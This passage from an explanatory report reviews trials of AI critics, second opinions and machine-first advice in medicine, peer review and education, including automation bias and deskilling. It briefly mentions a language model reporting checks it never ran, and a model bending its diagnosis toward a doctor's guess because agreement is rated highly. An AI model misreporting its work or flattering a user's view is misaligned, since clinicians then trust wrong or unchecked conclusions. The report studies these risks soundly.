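None of this significantly reduced errors of omission. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and a study of this size could easily have failed to detect a drop of half an event. Learning about the two kinds of error did reduce errors of commission, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

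This difference makes sense because a wrong recommendation gives the person a particular claim to check. When the aid says nothing, there is no message to label "Verify" and nothing to prompt the person to apply the training. Experience may not help much either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

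### Admitting ignorance

Designers could have the machine sometimes state that it has no opinion instead of staying silent. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these at once. A model trained on X-rays, laboratory results and vital signs estimated the likelihood of each cause. The researchers showed one randomly chosen group of clinicians all the estimates. For the other group, they replaced the wrong estimates, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

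On conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong estimate, and 55% when they saw the message. The message also changed the kind of mistake they made. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time without AI and 42% of the time with the message, about the same as with the wrong estimate, but unnecessary treatment returned to its level without AI.

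Before starting, the clinicians who saw the message had to confirm that it gave no opinion about the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some of them may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible estimates came to mind more easily. This resembles what happened with the mammograms, except that here a message explicitly stated that the system was giving no opinion.

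The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have affected the later ones and skewed the comparison with unaided work. The model was also an adviser rather than a critic. Still, the result is a good reason to test the wording of such messages before relying on them. A physician can tell what to do next from "Kidney dose not checked: no recent test result", but not from "no opinion".

The effect was also much smaller among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before. Their rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with the message than without AI, compared with 13 points for the others. The experienced users were more likely to be physicians and differed in other ways too, so it isn't clear that experience was the reason.

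The researchers in this experiment knew which estimates were wrong, but a real system has to work that out itself. Language models are not yet reliable at this. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that current medical models often commit to an answer even when the test explicitly allows them to abstain. It also distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from passing the case to a clinician. For a critic, asking is often better. If the kidney test is missing, requesting the result is more useful than only admitting ignorance.

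### Showing what was checked

A critic could instead list the checks it ran on each proposal. Beside an order, it might show that it had checked the drug against the patient's allergies and other drugs but hadn't checked the dose against kidney function. The example of the careless physician shows why this might work. If she relaxes only about the faults the critic covers, 69 errors remain in 1,000 plans, but if she relaxes about the others too, 144 remain.

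None of the experiments described here tested such a list, but the prescribing study suggests that it's worth trying. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were usually accurate, but not which kinds of error the system looked for, so the students couldn't focus their own checking on the errors it would miss. Researchers could repeat the experiment, showing the list to only one group and planting some errors that the system covers and some that it doesn't. The list helps if the students who see it catch more of the errors the system doesn't cover, without missing more of those it does.

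Physicians may stop reading the list of checks after a week, as they do with repeated warnings. They may also take "allergies checked" to mean that the patient has no allergies, when the critic only searched a record that nobody had filled in. A short note that appears only when the critic couldn't run a normal check would be easier to notice than a full list on every order, but it couldn't cover faults the builders never thought of.

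A language model can also report a check that it didn't carry out. Designers could run each check as a separate request, require a quotation from the record as evidence, and have ordinary software compile the list of checks from the results. The list would then show which checks ran, but not whether the model did them well.

### Planting known errors

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A hospital or software company could do the same for people who use a critic, by planting faults that the critic won't flag and recording how many people find. The evidence that this would make people more careful is weak. Lyell and colleagues report that researchers have tried several remedies, including exposing people to the machine's failures, with little success.

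Planted errors may be more valuable as a measurement, because the hospital can use them to estimate the increase in *h* for the formula. Suppose staff miss 40% of planted errors when the critic is off and 60% when it is on. If real errors behave the same way, reliance has raised *h* by half, from 10% to 15%, and the remaining error in the original example is 6.4% rather than 4.45%. The critic is still worth using, but it prevents about a third fewer errors than the hospital would have calculated. With 50 planted errors in each condition, chance could produce a gap this large about one time in 20, so the hospital would need many more to measure a smaller effect.

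The organization must either use fictional cases or have a reliable way to remove every planted fault, such as a wrong dose or a software bug, before it reaches patients or customers. A physician would probably notice a change to a plan she had just written, so testers would have to plant faults in the material she works from, such as a drug list from another hospital. That measures how carefully she checks other people's work, and she may be more or less careful with her own.

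## What do trials with current AI show about humans proposing first?

In most recent trials, professionals did somewhat better work with a good language model than without one. The trials give much weaker evidence that people should propose first, because most compare people who have AI with people who don't. The few that vary who proposes first have found small or inconsistent differences.

Discussions of these trials often run three designs together. Michigan Public (2026) tells of Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She would normally have sent the child home, but she credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with helping her. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Suppose another clinician notes the same sound and plans to send the infant home. An AI could help her in three ways:

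- **Review.** The AI comments on her notes and plan, perhaps pointing out that the plan does nothing about the heart sound. This is a critic.
- **Second opinion.** She enters her plan and then sees the AI's own diagnosis and plan, which she has to compare with hers.
- **Machine-first advice.** The AI's diagnosis is already on the screen when she starts to write her own.

To measure the effect of proposing first, researchers have to give every group the same model and the same cases, and vary only when the AI's answer appears. They should also have one group reconsider its answers without AI, because people catch some of their own mistakes on a second look. None of the trials described here does all of this.

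### AI Consult in Nairobi

Njeri used AI Consult, a tool belonging to Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the record system sends what she has written to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark, yellow as a bell that she can ignore, and red as a message that she must acknowledge before continuing.

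Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version commented only when the officer pressed a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct feedback. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In testing, the model also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

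The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits. About half the clinicians had AI Consult, and independent physicians checked the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in about every 14. These figures imply that roughly a third of the visits without AI contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. But patients in the two groups reported similar results. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

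OpenAI describes the study as a partnership with Penda, and most of the researchers worked for one or the other. The reviewing physicians also worked only from the written record. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the errors it prevented may have been gaps in the record rather than mistakes in care.

### A randomized trial of the same tool

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use Penda's record system with or without the tool, and followed 9,347 of their patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis.

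Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread differently among the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others.

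The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a program that comments on notes. They estimated that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The trial found clearer effects on the officers' records. Family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the better notes don't prove that officers made better decisions. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

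The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officers' responses unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Most of the advice was sound, so much of the possible benefit was probably lost when officers didn't act on it. The 42 poor alerts could have led officers to spoil a sound plan in at most about 4% of cases.

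The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, though visits with the tool tended to run slightly longer. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

Both studies compare a critic with no critic. Officers might have done better or worse if they had seen GPT-4o's diagnosis before writing their own. The improvement in their records is therefore evidence for the model and for the way Penda fitted it into the visit. It is not evidence about whether officers should write their diagnosis first.

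### Feedback for peer reviewers

At scientific conferences, researchers review each other's papers before the organizers decide which to accept. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested an AI critic of these reviews at ICLR, a large AI conference. Here, the person's proposal was the review. About an hour after a reviewer submitted it, the system privately posted comments that the reviewer could use or ignore.

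The researchers allowed the critic only to ask for vague criticisms to be made specific, point out that the paper already answered a question, or object to unprofessional remarks. It was not supposed to add new criticisms. Five linked language models drafted and checked the comments, and the system posted them only if they passed automated tests. The critic also had to quote the paper when it claimed that a reviewer had misunderstood something, so it rarely made that claim. One reviewer asked how the method performed on the Llama model. The critic pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

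Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews for AI feedback. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 pairs. But the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so this comparison covers only the most receptive reviewers. Across everyone selected for feedback, reviews grew by only about 14 words more than in the control group.

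The preference ratings measured how clear and informative the reviews were, and a clear criticism can still be wrong. Average scores didn't change significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, which was also not a significant difference. Having reviewers write first didn't always keep the AI's wording out of their reviews. After one reviewer complained that a paper dealt only with image classification, the critic suggested two questions to ask, and the reviewer added both word for word.

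This is good evidence that a carefully restricted critic can improve how people express their judgments. To find out whether reviewers should write first, a conference could randomly show some of them an AI assessment before they write and others the same assessment afterward, then compare their reviews of the same papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a similar comparison at ICML, another AI conference, using 940 papers that each had reviews written under two different policies on reviewers' use of language models.

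### Early experiments on the order

The modern case for having people answer first draws partly on *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). In the study, 199 participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals without losing the flavor, using suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either made their own choice first and could then revise it, had to request the suggestion, or had to wait for it.

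Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions under the three more demanding arrangements, taken together, than when they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. But they still followed some, and they tended to dislike the arrangements that most reduced this. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The result supports slowing people down, but it isn't strong evidence for having them answer first, because that was only one of the three arrangements.

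Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the order more directly in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings alongside the image, while others had to record provisional findings before seeing them. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. If a critic is usually right, users who become less likely to accept any of its advice may make more mistakes by rejecting good advice than they avoid by rejecting bad advice.

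The radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the others, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. They also rated the AI much lower for speed, even though recording provisional findings did not lengthen the task. A hospital that asked its staff which design they preferred would probably choose the one in which the AI goes first.

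### Doctors before and after the model

Later trials used language models, which can diagnose a much wider range of conditions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes a 2024 trial in which researchers gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model and let them use it as they liked. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians with only the usual reference sources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so access to a good model was not enough to improve physicians' diagnoses much.

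*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with doctors. The researchers randomized 70 physicians, by session, to one of two groups. The AI-first group saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group wrote their answers first, pasted them into the program with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the program could also produce a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with criticism of each one. The design therefore combines a second opinion with a review, and even the AI-first group could get some criticism of its own ideas.

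The AI-first group scored an average of 85%, and the group that answered first scored 82%. The researchers' baseline for doctors without AI was 75%, and the model alone averaged 87%. After adjusting for differences between cases and doctors, the AI-first group scored 3 percentage points higher, but the data were compatible with anything from 2 points lower to nearly 8 points higher. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better, a statistically significant difference. That result needs repeating because it is one of several comparisons in a study that Everett and colleagues call exploratory.

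Doctors who answered first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case against 631 for the AI-first group, though chance could explain the difference. Without the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, their average rises to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the AI first.

Doctors who answered first also changed some answers for the worse after consulting the model. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. All but one of the falls were by a single point out of four. Some of the net gain may not be due to AI, because the 75% baseline came from the same doctors' first answers and no group reconsidered its answers without the model.

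Most of the benefit in this trial seems to have come from the model. Doctors improved most of the way to the model's level whether they saw its answers before or after giving their own, and neither group significantly outperformed the model alone. Everett and colleagues credit their instructions to the model for the improvement over the 2024 trial, but doctors' practice with generative AI could also account for some of it. About a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

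A trial of treatment decisions had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians who used GPT-4 to manage patients scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. Using the model therefore adds time, and having people propose first may also add time.

### A hard set of rare diseases

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the orders on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Its program, PULSE, combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents working alone.

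Five junior specialists diagnosed every case themselves, then again after seeing PULSE's answer, and reached 48% to 56% accuracy. Among those who had PULSE from the start, three other specialists reached 45% to 60% and three residents reached 49% to 62%. These ranges overlap so much that they show no sign of an advantage for either order. The groups were also very small and contained different people.

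The specialists who answered first corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing PULSE's answer. They occasionally changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but every one of them improved overall. The group that answered first agreed with PULSE more closely than the specialists who had it from the start. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite with the veterinary radiologists.

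The difficulty of the cases may explain the difference. A specialist who is unsure which of two rare diseases a patient has has little reason to defend her first guess, whereas a radiologist can look at the X-ray again and rely on what she sees. Huang and colleagues suggest that having PULSE from the start let doctors treat it as one more source of information and keep their independence. The drawback of this independence was that, in 7% to 24% of cases, doctors who had PULSE from the start were wrong when it was right.

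In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that got six of the puzzles wrong. Some teams of four discussed each puzzle before consulting the AI, and others consulted it first. AI improved the results of both individuals and teams, and helped weaker performers most, but discussion with other people helped more than AI did. The experiment is a poor test of machine-first advice because there were only six teams, and every student had to answer alone before seeing the AI's answer, even in the teams that consulted it first.

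### When the person's answer changes the machine's

The usual argument for proposing first is that it keeps the machine's answer from influencing the person. The trial by Everett and colleagues found that the person's answer can also influence the machine. They had instructed the model to analyze each case independently, even when the doctor had already pasted in an answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first.

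This matters because a second opinion is useful mainly when it could differ from the first. Suppose a doctor wrongly settles on pneumonia in a patient with a blood clot in the lung. If the model sees her answer before analyzing the case, it may include pneumonia in its list of likely diagnoses and rank the clot lower. Its agreement may then make her more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Language models are prone to this because developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

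*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses published case records to simulate doctors sharing their reasoning with eight models. This input sometimes improved the models' recommendations and sometimes made them worse, as one would expect if a doctor's reasoning contains both useful clues and mistakes.

A simple way to partly solve this problem is for the program to send the model the case without the doctor's answer, store the result, and only then have it review the answer. The doctor still proposes first, but the model's initial analysis can't depend on her guess. If the model's conclusion changes after it receives her answer, the program can show both versions, so that she can see whether her reasoning supplied a missing fact or just pulled the model toward her view. A trial could compare this method with the one Everett and colleagues used by counting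 how often the model catches a wrong diagnosis that the doctor has already entered.

### AI as a second reader in breast screening

Many European screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, so AI can take over the second reading without changing the rest of the process. The AI systems in these trials are image-reading programs, not language models, and are much more accurate than the older software that marked suspicious areas on films.

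Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) ran ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms, and if any of them flagged a case as suspicious, it went to a discussion. One radiologist plus the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists and 246 for the AI alone. The radiologist's first assessment didn't depend on the AI's, so this pairing keeps the benefit of two independent readings. But the study provides little evidence about who should go first, since the readings would be equally independent in either order. Lunit, which makes the AI system, helped fund the study.

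The largest randomized trial, MASAI, tested something closer to machine-first advice than to a critic. In this trial of 105,934 Swedish women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI scored every mammogram for risk before anyone read it. It sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and gave the radiologists its score and marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and had about 44% fewer readings to do. Later results showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI, at about 1.6 per 1,000 women against 1.8. Public bodies and cancer charities funded the trial. It was a clear success for AI that goes first, but it doesn't show that radiologists would have done worse by reading first.

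A German study included something much more like a critic. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women in a national screening program where radiologists could choose to use an AI system. The system labeled some mammograms clearly normal before the radiologist read them. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal that the system had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. Radiologists accepted about a quarter of the nearly 4,000 alerts, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

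Cancer detection in that study was 17.6% higher with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. The gain can't be credited to the alerts alone, because the same radiologists also saw the labels on normal cases. The second radiologist might also have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the system. A randomized trial could settle much of this by giving every radiologist the labels and switching the alerts on for only half of the mammograms.

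## Does working with a critic build or erode skill?

The trials of AI second opinions and reviews mostly measured how well people worked while the AI was available. Someone who uses a critic for years will also face cases without it, because the network fails, she changes jobs, or the critic has no rule for the problem. How well she handles those cases depends on how using the critic has affected her own skill.

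One prediction is that a critic builds skill. The person using it still does the whole task, so she keeps practicing, and the criticism comes while the evidence that misled her is still on the screen. A blood-bank technologist who learns from a critic that a cell with a single dose of an antigen is poor evidence can apply that rule the next day without the program.

The opposite prediction is that a critic erodes skill, because people stop checking work they expect a machine to check. The technologist would still practice proposing an answer, but she would get less practice looking for errors in it. Both predictions could be true of the same person, who might learn the rule about single doses but lose the habit of asking whether her answer explains every reaction.

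### Turning the critic off

To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to measure people's performance without the critic, before and after a period of using it. Suppose technologists misidentify the antibody in 20% of difficult cases when they work alone and in 5% when they use a critic. After a year, researchers turn the critic off. If the technologists now get 12% wrong, they have improved, and if they get 30% wrong, they have lost skill.

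The researchers also need a group that never had the critic, because people improve with experience anyway. If colleagues without the critic went from 20% to 10% over the same year, the first group's 12% would mean the critic had slightly slowed their learning.

The technologists should also know that the critic is off. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed many more dangerous drugs when an alert failed to appear than when they knew the alerts were off. They can't have lost and regained their skill within one session, so the difference came from misplaced reliance on the alerts. But people who know they are working without help may take unusual care during a short test, so a few weeks of ordinary work without the critic would measure their skill better than one afternoon.

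### Students who learned to identify antibodies

The best evidence about a true critic comes from the Transfusion Medicine Tutor, the student version of AIDA. The program objected to errors and, on request, gave its own reading of a test result, but Miller and colleagues report that students were told to try first. The program then put arrows only under the antibodies for which the student had not drawn the right conclusion.

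Criticism alone did not teach beginners well. In early trials, students worked through whole cases with the critic running, and many seemed overwhelmed, though they had already covered the material in their courses. The developers added a paper checklist of the steps and five lessons, four of which taught parts of the task separately. They concluded that only reacting to errors may not be the most efficient way to teach.

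Obradovich (1996), in *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor*, reports two studies of the revised program. The first included 30 medical technology students who had finished their blood banking courses but had not started clinical training. The researchers randomly assigned half to the full program, with immediate criticism, the checklist and an instructor who answered questions. The other half did the same lessons with the immediate criticism turned off, and at the end of each exercise they saw a summary of how their answers differed from the correct ones and how an expert would have worked.

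Everyone worked on test cases before and after the lessons, with the criticism turned off. In the case before the lessons, the reactions looked as if one antibody had caused them, but two others had. None of the students in the full program solved it. After the lessons, 80% to 93% of them solved the test cases. In the comparison group, the share rose from one student in 15 (7%) to four (27%), which could be chance.

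This is a large effect, and the researchers measured it without the critic. But students in the full program could still use their checklist during the final tests, and some of their improvement was in steps the list would remind them to take. On the first test, nine of the 15 failed to check whether the patient's own cells lacked the matching antigen, and only one failed to on the equivalent test afterward. In the comparison group, the number was eight both times. The checklist is less likely to explain improvements in judgment. Seven students in the full program wrongly ruled out a correct antibody before the lessons and two did afterward, while the comparison group went from five to four. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

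The first study also can't separate the critic's effect from that of the instructor or the checklist. In the second study, 36 students used the full program without an instructor, and the share who solved the test cases rose from 19% to between 83% and 86%. The instructor therefore seems not to have been essential, though Obradovich's summary mentions no comparison group. Practice and end-of-case summaries had raised the first study's comparison group by 20 percentage points, so the critic probably doesn't account for all of the second study's gain.

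Students' own opinions would have been a poor guide to how much they learned. In the first study, 13 of the 15 students in the comparison group agreed that they had learned a great deal, as did 14 of the 15 in the full program. All 30 students would have recommended the program to others.

The final tests in the first study came right after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much the students remembered a month later, or whether using the critic every day at work would have made them dependent on it. A critic is most likely to build skill when students use it for a short course and the teacher then takes it away, because the students know they will soon have to manage without it.

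### Students who could ask for the answer

Recent studies of learning with AI have mostly used assistants that supply solutions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a GPT-4 assistant with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students practiced mathematics with one of the assistants or with only their books and notes, then took an exam without AI. One assistant worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave the answer to anyone who asked. The other had instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers.

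During practice, students who could get answers from AI scored 48% better than the group without AI, and students who got hints scored 127% better. On the exam, the students who had been able to get answers scored 17% worse than the group without AI, and those who had received hints did about as well as that group. The students who did worse did not realize they had learned less.

The first assistant proposed solutions, so this is evidence of harm from machine-first advice. The second was closer to a critic because it prompted students and often responded to their attempts. It prevented the harm, but although students scored much better in practice, they showed no lasting gain. The blood-bank students may have done better because their program commented whenever they made an error, whereas the mathematics students had to ask for help. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies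 also differ in subject, lesson length and students' age.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant that answered questions and wrote code. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was widest on debugging questions, and the programmers without AI had run into more errors during the task.

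This assistant also proposed solutions. A critic would presumably have let the programmers make their errors and then pointed them out, which might have preserved most of the practice. But programmers who paste in a critic's correction without reading the reason would learn little more than those who had the AI write the code. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who asked the AI for explanations did better on the quiz than those who handed it the work. Participants chose how to use the AI, though, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested to begin with.

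### Experienced endoscopists

The study most often cited as evidence that AI erodes professional skill concerns colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI systems for this task draw a box around anything on the live video that looks like a polyp. They prompt the endoscopist while she searches rather than review something she has proposed, so they aren't critics.

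Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that adopted such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. After adoption, the centers used the AI only on randomly chosen days. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before adoption to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

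Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI to detect polyps. A person who waits for the AI to draw a box around a polyp may well stop searching the edges of the screen.

But the comparison between the two periods was not randomized. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose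 a skill in three months, and thought the endoscopists might have changed their habits instead.

The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think this suggests that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the endoscopists in the control groups have already become worse at working without it. But a busier schedule or a healthier mix of patients would also lower the rate on days with and without AI. The decline in unaided detection was about as large after adjusting for patients' age and sex, which is some evidence against a change in patients but doesn't address workload.

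It also isn't clear how much the decline matters. The endoscopists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so they may mainly have missed small growths. Missing these can still matter, since patients of endoscopists with higher detection rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practice that part less and attend more to the rest, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills that people need when the tool fails. This is reasonable as a general point, but the study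 did not measure whether the endoscopists had improved at anything else, so there is no evidence that they had reallocated their skill and not just lost some of it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

### After the AI is gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to the test this question needs. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it. Here too, the AI prompted them during the search. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

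| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced endoscopists neither gained from the AI nor lost detectable skill afterward. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. A temporary decline would fit Osmani's idea of changed habits.

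There are at least two other explanations. The Norwegian experts got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be where much of the Polish decline occurred. And after adjustment for chance differences between endoscopists, the Norwegian data were compatible with a real fall in the experts' rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

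The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI, but the gain didn't clearly last. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the final phase as at the start. Patients in the final phase were also older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences tend to raise the detection rate. Some of these endoscopists did very few examinations in that phase, one of them only 14.

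A flat result can hide harm to trainees. On average, about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and people who are still learning might be expected to improve in that time. If similar trainees without AI would have improved, the AI held these ones back. The trial had no such comparison group, so it can't show whether this happened. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, so there may have been less improvement for the AI to prevent.

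Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. Those who already detected many adenomas kept their high rates. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team suggested that the endoscopists might have transferred skill from the examinations with AI to those without it, but conceded that the two effects are hard to separate because the same people did both kinds of examination throughout. Pedersen and colleagues add that over three years endoscopists may improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

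*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. A single before-and-after comparison of a prompting system is weak evidence that AI erodes the skill of experienced clinicians, and even weaker evidence that critics do.

### A year with a critic and a month without it

Nobody seems to have run a long-term trial that measures people's unaided performance before and after they work with a true critic. AIDA's experiment scored working technologists while the critic was on. The four designers who began to anticipate their critic's comments about telephone menus were evidently learning something, but the researchers did not then observe them without it. AI Consult has been used in Nairobi long enough for such a test, but the randomized trial compared clinicians who had the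 tool with clinicians who did not, and did not take it away from the first group.

A trial should recruit both beginners and experts because the predictions for them differ. A beginner makes many errors, so she should learn a lot from a critic unless she accepts each correction without asking why. But a critic introduced too early could prevent her from forming the habit of checking her own work. An expert makes few errors, so a critic teaches her little, and she could lose the habit of checking she already has. The most plausible guess is that critics help beginners more than experts, provided that beginners sometimes work without them.

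Blood banks would again be a good place to test this. Researchers could randomly assign technologists to spend a year with a critic, with a program that names the antibody first, or with neither. They would test everyone on new cases without assistance before the year, at its end, and some months later. The cases should include both errors that the critic covers and errors that it doesn't, because a technologist might learn from the critic's comments but neglect everything it never mentions.

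To detect a difference between error rates of 20% and 15%, the trial would need about 900 test cases per group, or 30 cases for each of 30 technologists. It would need somewhat more because one person's results tend to be similar from case to case. Each group in the first Transfusion Medicine Tutor study had 15 students, who solved two cases after the lessons. That was enough to detect the large effect of a first course, but not a slow change in the skill of working professionals.

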